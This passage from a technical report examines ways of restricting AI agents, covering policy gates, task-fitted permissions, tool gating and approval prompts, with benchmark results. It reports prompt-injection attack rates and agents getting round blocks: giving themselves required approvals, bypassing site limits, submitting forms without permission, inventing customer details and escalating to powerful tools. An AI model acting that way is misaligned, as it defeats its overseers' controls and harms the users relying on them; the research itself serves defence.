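Those runs used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. Ray ran 949 cases under each condition. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is very weak by current standards. The strict gate used the 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5, and the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7.

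| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented 41 attacks and lost about 70 completed tasks. The lighter gate's effects were small enough to be due to chance.

The share of blocked calls was a poor guide to lost work. In banking, the strict gate blocked 91% of calls, but task success barely changed, from 38.2% to 37.5%. In office tasks, it blocked 85% of calls, and success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%, a loss of nearly 40% of the completed tasks. The gate had no benefit there, because no attack succeeded without it.

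Blocking may also cause some harm. When Ray reran 389 of the cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes this as proof that a refusal can send the agent down a different path that ends in another attack. That seems plausible, but some of these cases could be ordinary variation between runs. Even with no gate, the number of successful attacks on the same cases fell from 45 to 38 between the two rounds.

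### What carries over to misreadings

All of these runs involved prompt injection, so the attack rates are weak evidence of how often an agent misreads an instruction. The loss of ordinary work is more relevant, because the strict gate blocked harmless tasks whether or not an attack was likely to succeed. The theoretical results described above also apply to misreadings, since none of them requires an attacker.

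The protection probably carries over least. Ray's judges scored whether a call broke a policy on matters such as security, privacy or authorisation, and a deletion the user seems to have requested may look fine on all of these. In another test, Ray gave judges pairs of identical calls, one requested by the user and the other prompted by text the agent had read. The 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. Judges can't use this difference in source to catch a misreading, because the misread instruction came from the user.

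Accidents in ordinary work are also rarer than attacks in a test where every case contains one. Suppose the strict gate led to the same loss of 7.4 completed tasks in every 100 in ordinary work, and that without it the agent would cause a serious accident once in 1,000 tasks. If the gate prevented nine-tenths of these accidents, the agent would complete about 80 fewer tasks for each accident prevented. If deleting production does as much harm as 100 clean-ups do good, as assumed earlier, the gate would be only just worthwhile.

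### Gates that raised task success

Blocking can also help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public test of customer service. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, and the airline's rules appear only in the agent's written instructions. If the agent cancels a ticket against the rules, the cancellation goes through with no error. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

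Reddy and colleagues added four short programs, called gates, that look up the booking before the agent changes it. If the change would break a rule, the gate rejects it and gives the reason. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second round with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a change, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

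A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain because there was no second round and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points.

The gates helped because the test compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change makes the task fail. In some tasks, the correct response is to change nothing. In one of these, a user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

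Reddy and colleagues also examined each gate's blocks, including those of a fifth gate they left out of the main set. They counted a block as false if the test's reference solution made the blocked change.

| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
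| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was a simple program that applied a fixed rule without a language model, yet it was wrong 40 times out of 42. The audit may undercount false blocks because a task can have acceptable solutions other than the reference one.

The paper attributes nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. That gate made no false blocks, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points, compared with an overall gain of 12. Removing any one of the other gates raised success, even the passenger gate, which also made no false blocks. These changes may be mostly noise, so the evidence for the gates together is stronger than the evidence for any single gate.

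In two further tests, such gates were not useful. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates added, though the difference could be chance, and a mistake in one gate had blocked some corrected requests. In another test of tool use, a gate that checked the form of each request never blocked anything. On eight selected airline tasks with many rule violations, the gain was 30 points, but results from selected tasks can exaggerate the benefit.

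A deployer could use the same approach for the database assistant wherever a record settles the question, such as whether a database has a backup or still receives traffic. The airline gates could rely on written rules that covered the mistakes. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

### Recovering after a refusal

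*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after a block in a simulated medical evacuation. The agent had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility quickly, but it didn't have the rules on who may receive it. A fixed program played the agent, so the shield was the only difference between runs.

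Without the shield, the agent delivered the record in all 400 runs but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of runs. The shield blocked at least one action in 308 runs, and the agent still made a permitted delivery in 80.5% of those. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

The shield raised the number of permitted deliveries from 92 to 340. The share of runs that ended in any delivery fell from 100% to 85%, because the agent abandoned 60 runs in which it could not reach a permitted facility. Whether a deployer sees this as a gain or a loss depends on whether a delivery that breaks the rules has any value to them.

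The recovery rate probably overstates how often real agents would recover, because the program responded correctly to every refusal. It read the reason, then tried another facility if the destination was wrong or requested authority if that was missing. Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. In 12 runs without an attack, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, though the same model without a shield had broken a rule in only one of 12 runs. Most of those refusals therefore occurred in runs that would probably have ended safely without the shield.

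### The "verifier tax"

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and calls the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely the "verifier tax". But it rates the finding at its lowest level of certainty, because it rests on one study that nobody has repeated.

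That study is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, in 2,970 runs. In one version the agent worked alone. In another it made a plan first, and a verifier (the same language model with a different prompt) checked each action against the rules. The table compares these two versions.

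| Model and tasks | All completed tasks | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe completion was already below 3% without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures. With blocking, they rose slightly in three of the four settings. The survey's explanation doesn't fit well, since the agents broke rules in nearly all their successful runs even when nothing blocked them. They often invented a customer's details. In one case with no verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the system accepted it.

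The 94% figure is also ambiguous. It comes from one model on the retail tasks, and Sah and colleagues describe it both as the share of forbidden actions that the verifier stopped and as the share of runs in which it stopped one. Yet even with the verifier, 20.9% of that model's retail runs completed the task by breaking a rule, almost as many as without it. The verifier probably caught different violations from the ones the final audit counted. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that reads only text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the company's records or the agent made it up.

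One proposed safeguard is a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This would stop the database assistant from using an invented identifier, but not from choosing the wrong one from a real list.

Sah and colleagues also stress that agents rarely recovered after a block. But these agents seldom succeeded even without one. They completed 21.3% of runs that had no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% of runs in which the verifier had rejected something but no tool had failed. The clearest drawback was the extra computing, since the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per run with planning and verification.

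### When blocking rescues a task and when it strands it

A block rescues a task if it prevents a mistake that would have spoiled the result and the agent can still complete the task correctly. Suppose the assistant tries to delete a production database when the engineer meant a staging copy. If the assistant learns from the refusal that the database is in production, it may look again and find the copy. Reddy and colleagues point out that some of their gains may come from such explanations and not from the blocks alone.

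The agent cannot finish a task if no permitted route exists, as in the abandoned evacuation runs, or if it cannot find one. In one airline task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five attempts. Extra attempts seem to help little. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the agent followed more than 95% of rejections with a different action that was accepted. But in the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. A harness that stops after two or three identical refusals and reports the problem to the user would probably lose very little. If the agent has misread the instruction, reporting the problem may be the most useful result available, because it lets the user correct the misunderstanding.

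An agent can also work around a block. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the relevant check. They discovered one of these gaps when an agent happened to take two permitted steps in an unusual order. The agent could also give itself the approval a rule required, until the researchers changed the system to accept approvals only from others.

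Anthropic reported similar behaviour in October 2026, saying that its Claude models had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, both in tests and in internal use. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists examples such as submitting forms without permission and bypassing limits on access to public data. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations. This closes every route to outside websites, but the evaluations can then no longer test how a model handles the live web.

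### What an evaluation should report

The studies above are hard to compare because they count different things. A deployer can avoid most of the confusion by running the same tasks with and without the restriction and sorting the pairs of runs by their outcomes.

| Without the restriction | With the restriction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Completed safely | Task rescued |
| Harm | Unfinished, no harm | Harm prevented, but a person has to finish the task |
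| Completed safely | Unfinished, no harm | Useful work lost |
| No harm | Harm | Harm that the restriction may have caused |
| Completed safely | Completed safely | No loss except delay and computing |

Each pair needs several repetitions. For unfinished tasks, evaluators should also report whether the agent had a permitted way to finish. If it did, a better explanation or a more capable agent might help. Otherwise, the deployer has to decide whether the rule is worth the lost work.

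Ray proposes that a report on a gate should state at least the rules and facts the gate relies on, the target rates for misses and false blocks, whether the agent can see that it was blocked, and the examples used to set the threshold. For the false-block rate, the report should also explain who or what decided that a block was false. Ray gives no false-block rate for the AgentDojo runs because the test records whether an attack succeeded in a run, but not which individual calls were wrong.

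Evaluations of blocking should also report the time and computing it uses. Of the six monitoring systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one had its delay measured in milliseconds, and no study in their survey measured the effect on total task time.

Tests of restrictions meant to prevent misreadings should use ordinary requests, some clear and some vague, in roughly the proportions that users produce. A restriction will look more valuable than it is if most of the requests are traps. If all of them are clear, the tests will show the useful work it blocks but few of the misreadings it prevents.

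A test with too few tasks can also miss false blocks. Kekatos and colleagues first tried their shield on nine harmless sequences of actions and saw no false blocks, but zero in nine is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. When they generated hundreds of varied cases, the shield refused all 33 attempts to open one kind of legitimate data connection, because two parts of the program recorded the same approval under different names. To be 95% confident that a restriction wrongly stops fewer than 1% of acceptable tasks, a deployer needs to test about 300 acceptable tasks without a single false block.

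## Can permissions be fitted to each task?

Most of the restrictions described so far stay the same whatever the user asks for. But an agent's tasks vary, so a fixed set of permissions is usually broader than the current task needs, and sometimes too narrow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of the database assistant's next 100 tasks only read data, 25 change staging and 5 change production. With fixed permissions, the company must either give the assistant permanent write access to production, which 95 of the tasks don't need, or let it fail at the other 5. If software could grant production access for those 5 alone, a misreading in any of the other 95 couldn't damage production, and the company would lose no work. To do this, the software would have to identify those 5 tasks, which is the difficult part.

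In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) found both problems in a small test with an agent that handled files and email. A permanent ban on changes stopped it from completing any of the 20 tasks, since they all involved writing something. A permanent policy that forbade only deletion let it complete 12.2 of them on average, but didn't stop it from following injected instructions to forward sensitive emails.

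Many online services also grant broad permissions. OAuth, a standard way of giving outside software limited access to an account, usually permits a whole type of operation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that needs to transfer $100 to Bob but receives permission to make transfers in general. Excess permissions are also common in ordinary automation. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

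### MiniScope and the smallest set for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate permissions from the agent's plan. They use OAuth scopes, which are named permissions that each cover one or more operations. The method works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, MiniScope takes the list of operations that each scope allows from the service's public documentation. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, it goes above the other in a hierarchy.
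2. The agent turns the user's request into a plan, which lists the operations it intends to perform.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.
4. If the agent doesn't yet hold all of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user to grant the missing ones.
5. A checker outside the model compares each call with the granted scopes. The checker also holds the user's credentials and attaches them only to permitted calls.

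The service's developers have already defined the scopes, so nobody has to write a policy. The calculation has the same form as the earlier search for a sufficient set of restrictions, but it minimises how broad the permissions are instead of how much work is lost.

Suppose the database service offers four scopes, and the engineer asks the assistant to "clean up the old database".

| Scope | Operations allowed | Cost |
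|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | list tables, list users | 2 |
| Read | list tables, read rows, view statistics | 3 |
| Tables | create, alter, rename and delete tables | 4 |
| Full control | all of these, plus delete databases and reroute traffic | 10 |

If the assistant understands the request, it plans to list the staging tables, read some rows to find out which tables are stale, and delete those. Let *c*, *r*, *t* and *f* stand for the four scopes in order, with the value 1 if the solver picks the scope and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises 2*c* + 3*r* + 4*t* + 10*f*, subject to one condition for each operation:

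- To list tables, *c* + *r* + *f* ≥ 1.
- To read rows, *r* + *f* ≥ 1.
- To delete tables, *t* + *f* ≥ 1.

The best choice is Read and Tables, with a penalty of 7. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately would add Catalogue, which would let the assistant list the users even though the task doesn't require it. Once the engineer approves Read and Tables, the checker rejects any attempt to delete a whole database.

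Suppose the assistant misreads the request and plans to delete an entire database. The solver then has to ask for Full control, and an engineer who expected to lose a few stale tables may well notice. But a plan to delete tables from production instead of staging needs exactly the same scopes as the correct plan, because the scopes don't distinguish between databases. The engineer sees the expected permission request and approves it.

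Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't protect against a wrong argument within a granted scope. They suggest an extension that would also limit each permission to the resources named in the plan, but leave it optional because more detailed requests could overwhelm users. With the extension, the engineer would see the word "production" in the request.

Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger. A scope that only allowed deleting databases would score 1, lower than a scope that allowed three read operations. A deployer can substitute a better measure, but there may still be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be just enough for a task without either being broader than the other. The solver might then pick one arbitrarily, even if a person would consider it much riskier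 than the other.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models found a smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. Depending on the model and the kind of task, the models' choices allowed on average 1.03 to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's. Because the solver's own answer defined the smallest set, the test shows that language models do this calculation poorly but doesn't show whether MiniScope prevents harm. MiniScope made the agent 1% to 6% slower. The evaluation covered permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many tasks the agent completed.

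The solver also found six connections between existing chatbots and other services that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connection only offered the ability to read them.

### Policies that a language model writes

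Scopes are too coarse to express a rule such as "send email only to colleagues". Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write such rules for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and some information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and gives a reason for each rule. An ordinary program then checks every action against the rules.

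In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails.

In the 20-task test, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. The permanent ban on deletion had almost the same effect on usefulness, but Conseca also stopped the agent from obeying the injected message in every task except one where the user had asked it to do whatever urgent emails requested. Some tasks failed because Conseca blocked a step that wasn't strictly needed, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and this simple agent couldn't find another way. These results are preliminary because they come from one old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

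Conseca writes the whole policy before the agent starts, so the policy can't reflect what the agent learns along the way. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the right permissions depend on an email that the policy writer isn't allowed to read.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by updating the policy after each step. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, and the system blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a change. A solver, a program that reasons about logical rules, then checks whether the new policy would allow anything the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval from a person or an automatic setting. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

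Suppose the first policy for "clean up the old database" lets the assistant only list databases and their tables. The assistant finds that production has the earlier creation date, and the language model proposes letting the assistant delete production. This change adds a permission, so the system must get approval. Replacing permission to delete staging with permission to delete production would also need approval, because deleting production wasn't allowed before.

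Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the test with injected instructions that Ray used. On ASB, another test of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed useful in both tests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy changes needed approval.

Under this guarantee, the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but it does not cover mistakes in the first policy. If the language model takes "the old database" to mean the production database and allows its deletion in the first policy, the solver will not flag the mistake, because no permission was added later.

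### How well do models write these policies?

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether models can fit permissions to each of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model had to state which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct answers, and test programs checked whether the agent could still do its job and whether an attack would succeed.

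Leading models often wrote policies that left out files the task needed and also allowed access to files it didn't need, some of them sensitive. A model that made only one of these mistakes would be fairly easy to correct. Giving a model more time to reason only made it more consistent in its own kind of error.

Splitting policy generation into two steps worked better. The model first simulates carrying out the task and lists everything it would need, then checks whether each entry is justified. This raised success on tasks with sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had been too tight, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A deployer who generates policies could easily copy this approach, since it only requires a second pass.

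Training may also help agents fit permissions to each task. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent gave permissions to helper agents that were checking a disputed boundary. Before training, it gave the helper that examined satellite images a whole folder and three tools. After training, it gave that helper two images, one data file and permission to read them. The trained agent completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained one completed four. One case is little evidence of how often narrower permissions would hinder the work.

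### Showing a tool only when the next step needs it

A deployer can also hide tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls its version "risk-aware causal gating". The deployer describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. Reading is low risk, a reversible change is medium, and anything irreversible or visible to outsiders is high. In the paper's test, two people labelled the tools and settled disagreements by choosing the higher level.

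At each step, software looks for the best sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal. It scores each sequence as

number of steps + *λ* × total risk

and picks the lowest score. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and *λ* sets how much the deployer wants to avoid risk. The agent sees only the tools that the best sequence calls for next. Medium- and high-risk tools also stay hidden until a trusted source has established certain facts, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient.

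Suppose the database assistant could free the space an old table takes up by either deleting the table or archiving it. Deleting it takes one high-risk step and scores 1 + 4*λ*. Archiving it takes three steps, one of them medium risk, and scores 3 + *λ*. If *λ* is 0, the software shows the deletion tool. Once *λ* exceeds 2/3, it shows the archiving tools instead. At Iyer and Babu's usual setting of 2, deleting scores 9 and archiving scores 5.

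In a controlled benchmark, gating blocked every high-risk call that an injected instruction tried to trigger through a hidden tool, while the agent still completed tasks that legitimately needed such tools. The pattern also held with seven commercially hosted models. The protection failed when the researchers let injected text forge the required confirmation.

The method offers less protection against misreadings. In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, the software counts an email's recipient as confirmed once the agent has read the original message. This may show that the address is genuine, but not that the user meant that person. Similarly, checking that a database exists doesn't show that it is the one the engineer wants to clean up. Gating also needs a formally specified goal, so someone or something has to interpret the request first, and a mistake there would make the software reveal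 the wrong tools.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

In the CaMeL design, as Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, the model that plans the agent's actions never sees untrusted content from outside sources. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and checks each action against rules about how the program may use those values.

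If the database assistant worked this way, the planner would take the engineer's request and write a program to find stale tables in staging and delete them. A comment hidden in one of the tables could not add a step to the program. It could at most affect a value, such as a table name, and the interpreter would track where that value came from.

Permissions are easier to fit to a task when its steps are clear in advance than when the agent has to take instructions from what it reads. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested designs with task-specific permissions in software repositories, where the documentation often contains real commands that a developer would want the agent to follow.

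Separation doesn't prevent misread requests, because the planner receives the engineer's words as trusted input and may still misunderstand them. It could even make a misreading more likely if the planner can't see the facts that would show which database is old. A deployer who uses this design mainly to prevent accidents would be protecting against a different problem.

### Do agents limit themselves?

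An agent's permissions may give it several ways to do the same job. Generous permissions would be less dangerous if the agent always chose the least powerful option. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three ordinary ones and three with higher privileges. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but retrying would work.

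The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most of the better models began with an ordinary tool and turned to a high-privilege one after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool in 13 and after two in 35. This is worrying for restrictions in general, because a blocked action also looks like a failure to the agent, which may then use any more powerful permission it has to get around the block.

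Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Training models to refuse harmful requests made little difference to their choice of tools, and one of the two models tested got worse, going from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents to use the least powerful tool helped, but less so after failures. Training specifically on tool choice worked best. The researchers showed models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for moving to powerful ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the trained models kept about 96% to 100% of their scores on general tests. However, the ordinary tools failed once and then worked in both training and the test, so the models may partly have learned to try again, which wouldn't help when a tool is really broken.

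### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler approach on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and compared agents given the labels, an instruction to use the least privilege, both, or neither. The agents were free to ignore the labels and the instruction.

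Privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices in every model that made such choices often enough to measure a change. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels showing the tool's response time, which is irrelevant to privilege, didn't reduce the rate for any model, so the reduction seems to come from the information about privilege. In a smaller test on two models, most of the reduction remained after 30% of the label values were replaced with random numbers.

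But the benchmark's counting method exaggerates the improvement. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a high-privilege one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a second try with an ordinary tool would have worked. With no labels or instruction, Kimi K2.5's over-privilege rate was 18.0%, yet it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The rates in the original study probably understate the problem in the same way.

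A better measure is the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any high-privilege tool, shown here for six of the eight models.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
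| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |

For most models, labels alone changed the order in which the agent tried tools more than they changed the outcome. The instruction had a larger effect, perhaps because it told the agent to retry at the same privilege level. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi did best with both, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone.

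Claude's figures are low partly because of how the tasks were scored. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is reasonable but counts as an unfinished task. Llama's figures fell because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Its over-privileged rate without any help was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in this one, which shows how much these rates depend on the set-up.

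A deployer can add labels and an instruction with little effort, so they are worth trying. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that they should supplement enforced limits, not replace them. That seems right, because even with the best combination, most models still used powerful tools in many scenarios. Labels also address only unnecessary power. An agent that believes it should delete the production database will see deletion as a privilege the task requires.

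### Permissions that expand and shrink

Labels could do more if using a powerful permission drew on a limited budget. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it borrow more, up to a limit set by the owner. Each extra permission expires after a while, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. When it plans, the agent can see how much budget each permission would use, and it can give back a permission early to save budget.

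More powerful permissions cost more. As a possible scale, Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They multiply the cost by

1/(1 − *φ*)

where *φ* measures how close the agent is to a combination that the organisation forbids. For example, it might forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change or send things. An agent with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. It can't get the third at any price. What the agent has read may stay in its memory, so giving back the permission to read sensitive data doesn't lower *φ* until the session ends.

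Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It would probably leave agents with fewer unused permissions, and if an agent kept borrowing the same permission, its owner would have a reason to review the baseline. But the budget looks like weak protection against a single mistake, because it is used up according to how long the agent holds a permission, and deleting a database takes only a moment. The absolute ban would protect better, since an organisation can use it to forbid operations such as deletion.

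### When the policy repeats the misreading

All of these methods have to interpret the task, and the software that sets the permissions may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way the agent does. The mistaken action would then pass every check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that an agent's actions should stay within what a person actually delegated, but software can only estimate what that was. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that their policies are only as good as the policy writer's understanding of what the user wants.

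The objection is strongest when the user hasn't made clear which object they mean. In UnderSpecBench, agents that acted on the vaguest targets usually chose the wrong object, and a policy writer working from the same words would probably struggle too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also notes, in discussing earlier work, that errors increase when requests are incomplete or tasks are poorly defined. When the target was fully named in UnderSpecBench, the agents' more common mistake was doing more than the task required. Fitted permissions look more promising in those cases, because the policy writer can tell from the instruction which object the agent may touch.

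Fitted permissions may also limit the damage from a misreading they fail to prevent. If the policy wrongly lets the assistant delete production tables but nothing else, the company can still restore the tables from backups.

Another reply is that the policy writer may understand the request even when the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent misreads one task in a hundred. If the policy writer makes the same mistake in half of those cases, the policy prevents half of the harm. If their mistakes were unrelated, the policy would prevent almost all of it. Their mistakes seem to be related, since many of the wordings that led one agent to do harm in Jones and colleagues' tests also misled other agents. Those wordings were unusually misleading, so the tests don't show how often mistakes overlap on everyday requests, but they do suggest that a second model would catch some misreadings and miss many.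 The main tests of Progent and causal gating used attacks, so they don't show how often a policy writer makes the same honest mistake as the agent.

Software could also check whether the request is clear before granting any permissions. *MetaPermit* (2026) has a language model answer five questions about each proposed action: whether the user wants anything done, how clear the aim is, how risky the step would be, whether the tool is needed and whether its inputs match the aim. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Asking about clarity separately is a good idea, since a model that only looks for gaps might find more of them than an agent trying to finish a task. But a model that confidently reads "old" as production will rate the goal as clear. The models in LPS-BENCH rarely handled ambiguous instructions safely, so there is little reason to expect models to judge ambiguity well.

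A more cautious approach is to grant only read access at first, as in the Progent example. The agent can then inspect both databases before it is allowed to change either one, and its request for more permission shows which one it intends to change. This works only if the first policy is narrow and whoever approves the request knows what the user meant. Approving every request automatically would remove the benefit.

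The most dependable safeguard is to combine the policy derived from the instruction with limits that come from elsewhere, and to let the agent do only what both allow. Progent supports permanent rules that apply to every task, and the elastic proposal forbids certain combinations. MiniScope's scopes come from the service rather than the request, but they don't help if they treat staging and production alike. A separate login for each database would distinguish them. If the assistant normally holds only the staging login and "old" is misread as production, the policy grants a permission the assistant can't use.

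The evidence for this reply comes more from incidents than experiments. In the PocketOS case, a policy based on the agent's guess about staging would have allowed the deletion, while a token limited to domain settings would have stopped it whatever the agent believed.

Fixed limits bring back some of the inconvenience that fitted permissions were meant to remove, but a deployer can limit this to a few tasks. In the example at the start, the company could require a ticket naming the exact database before the assistant receives the production login. That would delay the 5 tasks in 100 that change production, but software could still set the permissions for the other 95.

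## When should a person be asked to approve an action?

With an approval prompt, the agent can still do all its usual work as long as the person answering agrees. But the prompt takes that person's attention, and it prevents harm only when they notice that something is wrong.

### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action comes from a misreading, *L* the loss if the mistaken action runs, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of interrupting the reviewer. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), plus *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

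*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

As a made-up example, suppose the database assistant is about to delete a staging database. The chance of a misreading is 1%, the loss would be $2,000, and the engineer catches half of all mistakes (*d* = 0.5). Asking for approval then saves $10 on average, which justifies taking $2 of the engineer's time. But if the engineer has stopped reading prompts closely and *d* has dropped to 0.05, the prompt saves only $1 and isn't worth the interruption.

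A reviewer who sees many prompts may also check each one less carefully. Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of a misreading. A misreading could do $2,000 of damage in each of five actions, but only $20 in each of the other 95. Asking about all 100 costs $200 in attention, and if *d* falls to 0.05 as a result, the prompts prevent about $6 of damage a day on average. Asking about only the five costs $10 and, with *d* at 0.5, prevents $50.

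The deployer can also block the action, so an engineer has to do it by hand. Suppose this wastes $30 whenever the action would have been correct. The table shows which choice has the lowest expected cost, with *p* still at 1% and *c* at $2.

| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Allow if the loss is | Ask if the loss is | Block if the loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
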